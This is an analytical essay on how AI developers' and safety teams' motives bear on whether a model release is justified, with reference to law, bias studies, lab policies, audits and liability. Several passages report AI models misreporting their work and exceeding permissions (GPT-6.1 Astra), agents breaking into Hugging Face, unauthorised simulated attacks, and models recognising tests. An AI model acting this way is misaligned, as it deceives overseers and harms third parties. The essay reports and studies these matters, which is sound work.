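*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a decision by Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could support his choice, but it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave seemed contrived. The government then dropped the question.

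Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials often also have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that these alone do not make a decision unlawful. His view is close to Gardner's rule that one permitted reason is enough as long as the person really acted on it. Justice Thomas objected that opponents of almost any policy would now look for evidence of a pretext.

Unlike government agencies, companies don't normally have to explain why they sell things. The best argument for treating AI companies like agencies is that a company releasing a dangerous system also decides for people who have no say. But cancelling a release because the company's stated reason was a pretext could do serious harm. Suppose that B tells a regulator it wants to save lives, and a court finds emails showing that B never cared. If the model's 5,000 lives saved and 500 lives lost would be spread evenly over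 five years, a three-month delay while B rewrites its application would lose a net 225 lives.

A supporter of the rule can answer that it improves later decisions, because officials who must give their real reasons will look for good ones. Gardner's instrumental argument takes the same form. It was a weak reason to call a lucky act unjustified, but it is a much better argument for a rule, since a rule is meant to govern many decisions.

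### Why an estimate depends on who makes it

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments with students who read the evidence from a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The experimenters assigned one student in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other to play the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each student privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

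When the students knew their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6 per cent failed to settle, so much of the bias must have arisen during the reading. In a later experiment, having students write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating cut the gap from about $22,000 to less than $5,000. Warning students about the bias didn't help, because they expected it to affect only the other side.

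Medical research is a closer comparison to engineers measuring a risk than students arguing about a road accident. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The funded studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 funded ones would. The funded studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and more of them properly kept participants and researchers from knowing who was getting which treatment.

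Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of the company-funded trials. Companies may pay for studies of drugs that they already expect to work, but that can't explain this result, because rival drugs can't all be better than each other. Sponsors could get such results without falsifying anything, by choosing a dose or a measure of success that suited their drug.

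Even a defender of the balance view has a reason to look at motives, because they can affect how reliable a safety judgement is. Suppose that half of all new models are too dangerous to release. A disinterested reviewer clears 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who profits from releases clears 98 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. A model cleared by the disinterested reviewer then has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, compared with about 62 per cent for one cleared by the reviewer who profits. But if the reviewer who profits rejects a model, it has about a 95 per cent chance of being dangerous, because such a reviewer rarely rejects a safe one.

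Motives matter here only as evidence about the balance of benefit over risk. If independent testers have already measured the risk well, knowing that the developer is greedy adds nothing to that evidence. On the reasons view, however, the greed could still make the release unjustified.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

AI companies' release policies are mostly balance tests that the companies apply to themselves. Anthropic's did not start out that way. Its first version, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment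 made no exception for large benefits or careless competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why.

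If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its decision partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what good its own models do and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the founders can dissolve the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

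Anthropic's firmest promises concern models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

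Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the highest risk level for cyber attacks.

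OpenAI's 2025 clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only after a competitor has acted, while Anthropic may also rely on what it expects competitors to do. But OpenAI only has to be more careful than the least careful developer. Both clauses require the company to state publicly that it is relying on its competitors' conduct, so a company that used competitors as a pretext would at least leave a written claim that others could check.

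### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Free Press Journal).

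The decision is strong evidence that the model had a real problem, because OpenAI would have profited from releasing it. It also shows that OpenAI did not behave like developer B, which would have released its model whatever its check showed.

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that it acted to protect the public. Customers also dislike software that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so a company interested only in sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, since its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. But it had commercial reasons to launch, too. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to keep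 an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. A developer's reasons would be easier to judge if its model pleased customers and endangered only other people.

OpenAI's release of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, makes its standard harder to identify. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cyber exercises. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the exercises were not real, so OpenAI may have had good grounds for releasing GPT-6 but not GPT-6.1. But Jain did not say which two safety evaluations GPT-6.1 had done worse on, so outsiders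 cannot compare the two decisions.

Costly decisions nearly always allow this kind of doubt. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that Anthropic made and reports Amodei's remark that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. That makes it less likely that events forced Anthropic to postpone. But part of the work during the delay was to stop people from stealing its models and technology, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

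When a company holds a model back, regulators have little reason to determine its motive, because the public is equally safe whatever the motive was. They have more reason to find out what would have led the company to release the model, since that would help them predict its next decision.

### Recording the grounds before the decision

A regulator could apply the lesson of *Chenery* by requiring a company to write down its grounds before it releases a model, and accepting no others later. This would stop a company from releasing a model first and looking for a justification afterwards. Developer C would have no grounds to write down, because it never looked at the evidence.

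Anthropic's policy only partly does this. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it starts using certain powerful models internally between reports, the next report must explain how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. An explanation written months later may be honest, but its writers already know how things turned out.

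A company can cheat a test of its reasons by discussing revenue in meetings but citing lives saved in its documents, as Ross's department did with voting rights. Babcock and Loewenstein's results suggest making the company list the weaknesses in its own case. Letting more people read the record could also help. Anthropic must share the full version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if it doesn't match what they saw.

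### Fixing the stopping conditions in advance

A company can also announce beforehand which results would make it stop a release. Of all the tests, this comes closest to dealing with B, because if the condition is binding, a bad result stops the release whether or not B's managers care about it.

The weakness is that companies can change the condition. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval from three months to six, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter interval led to rushed and worse tests, which may well be true. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious. These arguments are reasonable, but a company that wanted to escape its own limits could use them too.

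The same problem arose with the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had come to see the old policy as binding, and says Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But a critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong says nearly every Anthropic employee he spoke to had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment.

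Even when a condition stays the same, people can dispute whether the company has met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-sale filing of November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI-assisted research. That threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, and Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. As Zinner says, both statements can be true. But some of Anthropic's duties begin only when it decides that a particular *model* has met the threshold, so whether those duties apply depends on which statement counts.

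Shared limits would be harder for one company to rewrite. In a proposal reported in December 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also misses improvements from letting a model reason in steps, so a developer could make a model much more capable without appearing to approach a threshold.

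### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured, written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has this form. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be deceptive or otherwise badly behaved, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and direct tests of the new models' behaviour.

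The value of four kinds of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If the errors are independent, all four will miss it one time in 625. But if they always fail together because the model recognises that it is being tested, all four will miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

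A safety case should expose developer E, because a reviewer would ask where its flattering estimate came from. But a company can start from the conclusion and collect whatever supports it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years. They did not need to lie, because they treated the document as paperwork for a decision already made.

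### Outside audit

An auditor can check a developer's evidence as well as its argument. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to internal data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider can accept a company's conclusion about risk and still doubt how the company interprets its own rules.

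But other people could not fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons: the evidence was commercially sensitive, and publishing it could have helped competitors move faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it would always support keeping secret whatever made a company's research go quickly.

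Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

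Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but Anthropic still selects them, with the Trust's approval. A full review is compulsory if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, but people inside Anthropic or the Trust judge whether these conditions are met. The Trust can also require a review of all or part of any other report, though that review may be private. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for outside audits by law, and Amodei has called for compulsory testing and for regulators with the power to block releases. Companies can still look for a lenient auditor, however, unless auditors are assigned at random or paid centrally.

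### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The EU's new product liability rules are a milder version, because the injured person still has to show that the product was defective. They cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

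Making a company pay for any deaths is appealing because nobody needs to investigate its reasons or trust its estimates. If the company knows it will pay, it has a financial reason to estimate the deaths accurately.

This works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a court values each life at $10 million. Each of the five developers then has a one in ten chance of owing $50 billion for 5,000 deaths, an expected cost of $5 billion. If releasing the model would earn a developer $3 billion, it will hold the model back. But a developer with only $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $2 billion and it will release the model. It would do the same even if the accident could kill 50,000 people. A company can exploit this limit by putting a dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents, but no insurer could cover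 a catastrophe, and nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone.

Full payment can also stop a good release. The 5,000 lives the model is expected to save are worth $50 billion on the same scale, far more than the harm, but the company collects only $3 billion for them. It would hold back a model that people have good reason to want.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that a company should pay extra damages if it causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. American courts usually award such damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement because his aim is to make companies take account of the risk of such disasters.

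### Which developers would the tests catch?

The table shows how the five developers fare under these tests, assuming the tests work as intended, E's supervisors accept its estimate unless someone reviews it, and only D's release killed anyone.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds recorded in advance | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping conditions fixed in advance | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
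| Reviewed safety case or outside audit | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Strict liability | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays for 5,000 deaths | Pays nothing |

Strict liability falls only on D, which was as careful as A. That may be fair to the victims' families, who have lost just as much whatever D's reasons were, but it misses C and E, the developers whose bad decisions a review of the evidence reveals.

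B passes every test. To catch it, a regulator would need emails or witnesses, as in the census case. On the balance view, the regulator should then still leave the model on the market, because its benefits exceed its risks. But B has shown that it would ignore an unfavourable result, so the regulator would have good reason to impose a binding stopping condition on B's next model.

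## Do the motives of safety teams bear on whether a release is justified?

In most companies, the people who check whether a product is safe are not the people who decide to sell it. Suppose that everyone on developer B's safety team wants the model to save lives. After testing it, they expect it to save 5,000 lives and cause 500 deaths, and they approve the release for that reason. The team reasoned as developer A does, but the executives want only the revenue and would have overruled a refusal. To apply the reasons view to B, we first need to know whether the company's reason was the team's or the executives'.

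### Whose reasons are the company's?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can have beliefs and aims of its own and act on them. On their account, a company's beliefs depend entirely on what its members think and how it combines their views, so it doesn't need an extra mind. It can still believe something that most of its members don't.

For example, suppose that three directors agree to release a model only if it is both safe enough and useful enough.

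| Director | Safe enough? | Useful enough? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose most of a company's directors think a model is safe enough and most think it is useful enough, but most oppose releasing it. If the company votes separately on safety and usefulness and lets those votes decide the release, it will release the model because it is safe and useful, even though only one director believes it is both. So to find a company's reason, we have to look at how it reached its decision rather than count the people who hold that reason.

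List and Pettit use a flask of boiling water to explain how a group can control what its members do. When a sealed flask bursts, one molecule cracks the glass, but if that molecule had missed, another would have done it. The boiling made it nearly certain that one of them would. Similarly, a company can make it nearly certain that somebody will carry out its policy. At B, the executives' wish for revenue would have led to a release whatever the team found. If the executives just filed the team's report and went ahead, the team's reasons did not explain the decision.

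However, we can't always tell why something happened from what would have happened otherwise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides on his own to do something, while someone else stands ready to force him if he changes his mind. The second person never has to step in, so the first man acts for his own reasons. The same could be true of B. If the team had the authority to release models, and the executives would have stepped in only after a refusal, then the evidence led B to release this one.

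| How B decides | What explains the release | If the evidence had been bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The executives decide and file the team's report | Revenue | They release the model |
| The team decides, but the executives would overrule a refusal | The evidence | They release the model |
| The team decides, and a refusal is final | The evidence | Nobody releases the model |

A supporter of the reasons view can attribute the team's reasons to B in the second and third rows, but not in the first. A regulator should care more about the last column, which shows that the second company is as dangerous as the first.

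A team can also influence how a company releases a model without influencing whether it does. Suppose B's executives would have released the model anyway, but the team persuaded them to add a filter that cut the expected deaths from 2,000 to 500. The team's reasons then explain the filter and the 1,500 lives it is expected to save, even though the executives released the model for revenue.

Finding the company's reason does not excuse its members. List and Pettit want to hold companies responsible as well as individuals, partly because otherwise no one may be held responsible. They cite the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts did not convict anyone. The same could happen at an AI company if the safety team says it only gave advice and the executives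 say they relied on the team.

### Is there a rule against working there?

B's model has a clearly favourable balance. Some people think nobody should work at a company whose product might kill everyone, even to make the product safer. They appeal to a *deontological bar*, a rule that ordinarily forbids a kind of act even when it would have good consequences.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, explains such rules with the example of assassinating a bad elected leader. The killing might save lives, but many more people believe they can predict this than actually can. If they all acted on their predictions, every leader would face constant assassination attempts.

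He then considers people who join the least irresponsible AI company to help it beat its rivals. If its product has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a rival's has a 90 per cent chance, joining may reduce the danger, but it also looks like endorsing something evil. Someone had run an online poll asking whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as their colleagues.

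Scott Alexander tries several general rules. One requires people to act as though everyone would follow their example. This forbids assassinating leaders, but it would also make Ukraine abolish its army. Another only forbids being the first to break a working norm. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it also lets bloggers spread misinformation for good causes, since plenty of others already do. His best attempt forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that people who follow it are at the mercy of people who don't.

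He concludes that people who support AI companies are not violating a prohibition, because the companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But he notices that the same reasoning would also permit the less brutal guard to take the job.

The difficulty seems to arise because he returns to the rule about working norms, which he had already rejected. His best rule would require a safety researcher to show that careless people will endanger everybody if careful ones stay away, not just that others have broken the norm. That argument is possible, but the guard could similarly argue that quitting would leave the prisoners to crueller guards.

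Comparing what the two jobs involve is more useful. A guard who is 90 per cent as brutal as his colleagues still beats prisoners, whereas a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a model does not hurt anyone by looking. If there is a bar, it applies most clearly to the people who make the model more powerful. It applies to the researcher only as far as her work helps them, though it may help them a lot.

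One reply to Scott Alexander is that these bars depend on what a person believes. The supposed rule forbids working for a company that is likely to cause a catastrophe, not for one that uses AI to help puppies. On this view, an employee breaks the rule only if she herself thinks her company is likely to cause a catastrophe. A critic who thinks she has underestimated the danger should say so, rather than accuse her of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share his beliefs.

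This is fair to someone who has studied the danger and honestly thinks it is small, but too generous to someone who avoids the evidence, as developer C does. The belief should therefore probably also have to be reasonable. It also does not help an employee who agrees with the critic about the danger.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is such an employee. In November 2025, he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks that Anthropic could well play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

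Carlsmith thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. After working on the problem for much of the previous year, the most promising plan he could find was to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve it in time. He does not believe the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of any company developing superintelligence. The only argument for developing it that he finds viable is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he would prefer governments and companies to make sure nobody does until they understand it much better.

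He joined because he thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. AI companies are well placed to do useful things such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also thinks a person can do good work at a company that does more harm than good. He will help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, but he concedes that most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey such documents.

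Carlsmith's position is consistent, but it gives Anthropic only limited support. What he hopes to achieve is a reason for him to take the job, and it could be an excellent one even if Anthropic ought to stop building more powerful models. If Anthropic later releases a dangerous system, it can't justify the release by pointing out that thoughtful people joined to reduce the danger. It would have to show that the release was better than the alternatives, including withdrawing from the race. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to withdraw, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

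### Good motives with a bad balance

A safety team can mean well and still make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so she would break her neck instead of an ankle. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, even if you did it out of kindness.

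They think some AI safety work is like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen, where a serious failure is one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

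Suppose that without a certain safety measure, the first failure has an 80 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 20 per cent chance of killing a million. The expected death toll is 208,000. The measure delays the failure until AI is more powerful, when each outcome has a 50 per cent chance, so the expected death toll rises to 505,000.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the objection that the measure might prevent failure altogether. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, whereas almost any careless use of power can do damage. Even if AI helps to make AI safer, the danger may sometimes exceed the protection, and one such period could be enough to cause a failure.

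These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain. In the invented example, the measure would reduce the expected deaths if it had more than about a 59 per cent chance of preventing failure for good. A team that only hoped to delay the first accident would not meet this demanding standard. The team could also do better by limiting the damage from a failure, like putting a mattress under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same fallible people and devices make this difficult too.

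A critic of *AI Safety* on LessWrong objects that the paper overlooks the main measure many people worried about AI are asking for, which is to stop development. Telling the climber to come down is also a safety measure, and it doesn't lead to a higher fall. The objection seems right, and it limits the paper's argument to safety work that allows development to continue.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe another way that safety work could backfire. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the device and destroys humanity. They think some researchers should work on *accident leveraging*, which means making it more likely that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban, though they do not conclude that people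 should never prevent accidents.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply, Sterri and Skjelbred accept that safety work may backfire. But they doubt that it is permissible to pursue a strategy that makes serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They add that there may be no useful warning, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They admit that their own proposal, to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to automation, also relies on letting people suffer some harm.

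Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they never proposed causing accidents or standing by while they happen. They want to put more effort into what happens after an accident. That is a reasonable clarification, but on a simple count of lives, with 100,000 people in the small city and eight billion in the world, losing the city would be worth it if this raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 80,000. An engineer who switched off the device for that reason would be using the city's people as a means of frightening everyone else, much as the terror bomber does. Most supporters of the balance view would want to give extra weight to the reasons against using people in this way.

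If a safety team's work makes the risks of a release outweigh its benefits, the team's good intentions cannot justify the release on either of the main views, because the reasons view also requires a favourable balance. Those intentions may still excuse the team, especially if nobody could have been expected to foresee the result.

### Poor motives with a good balance

Suppose the engineer who built B's filter did it only for a bonus. The filter still prevents 1,500 expected deaths, and nobody would want B to remove it. The reasons view does not imply that this work was wrong either, because building a filter does not normally infringe anyone's rights and so needs no justification. Approving the release does need justification, because it helps expose people to a product expected to kill 500 of them.

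Safety work often pays for itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI companies would serve their own interests by moving resources into safety, because he expects more people would then adopt and buy their products. According to Sterri and Skjelbred, training models on people's ratings of their answers was arguably crucial to making the models reliable enough to sell. Researchers developed this method to make AI follow human wishes. The same research can therefore make current products safer and help fund more dangerous ones later, whatever the researchers intended.

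A company that does safety work to increase sales will probably concentrate on faults that its customers notice. Customers complain if a model deletes their files, but few of them will check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company tests only for the first kind of fault, its products may look safer each year while the most serious danger grows. We could discover this gap by looking at what the company tests, without asking why it chose those tests.

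Companies can also use safety work as publicity. Suppose B's advertising of its filter and its twenty researchers persuades a hospital regulator to cancel an inspection that would have prevented 1,600 deaths. The filter prevents only 1,500, so the filter and its advertising together do more harm than good, whether or not the researchers are sincere. Sincere researchers may even be more useful to the advertisers, because outsiders have better grounds for trusting them.

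Carlsmith worries that people will take his move to Anthropic as a sign that he approves of everything the company does, so he published his disagreements before he started. For example, he believes he is more worried than most Anthropic staff about AI systems escaping human control. Not everyone who hears that he has joined will read these disagreements, but a careful reader can use them to correct the impression.

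### What motives predict

Knowing what people want can help us predict what they will do when the evidence is less favourable. It can also help us judge how far to trust their account of the evidence, since the experiments with students and the reviews of drug trials found that people's interests can distort their assessments. But people's sincerity is a poor reason to trust their account if it results from those interests.

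Häggström's account of the distrust between AI companies gives a reason for caution. Their founders may all have sincerely believed that the technology would be safer in their hands, but at most one company can be the safest. People who make this comparison also have much to gain from judging in their own favour. They can do so without lying to anyone, because it is easy to notice a rival's recklessness and see one's own as a response to it.

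Pay can have a similar effect. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asks why Carlsmith is comfortable accepting shares in the company. He might have to report that further training or release would be unsafe, and he could lose a large sum if Anthropic took his advice. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and to lose the value of the shares, but he accepts that some risk of bias remains. A company could reduce that risk by paying its safety staff in cash or in shares of businesses unrelated to AI.

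What people do together can also reveal their motives. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI could soon start to improve faster than people could understand or control, and said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace.

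The signatories had a recent reason to worry. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also broken into at least one other company (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

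The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies dislike the pace at which they work, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so most signatories risked little by agreeing with their employers. He also quotes an early estimate, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Signing may still have felt risky to some people. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134.

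Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz largely shares his fears but defends the mild wording, arguing that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. If he is right, the letter reflects what a large group could agree on, and some signatories probably fear much worse.

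People give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, so resignations are usually better evidence of motives. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned.

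Other employees may have stayed quiet because they could not afford to do the same. In an earlier letter, AI staff asked companies to give up agreements of this kind. The Hill reports that some of them feared retaliation and thought ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because many of the risks were still legal.

Resignations also change the makeup of the team. Suppose eight of B's twenty researchers think the next model is too dangerous and leave in protest. The other twelve may then approve it unanimously. An outsider who sees only the vote will think the evidence is stronger than it is, so a company that cites its team's approval should also say who has left and why.

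### Judging the work and judging the worker

We should judge safety work by the difference it makes, compared with what would have happened if somebody else had done the job. That difference includes the harm the work prevents, the more powerful products it makes possible and the trust it attracts. Our judgement of the worker should depend on what she knew, what she wanted and what she would have done if the results had been bad. Scanlon's distinction between permissibility and blame allows both judgements.

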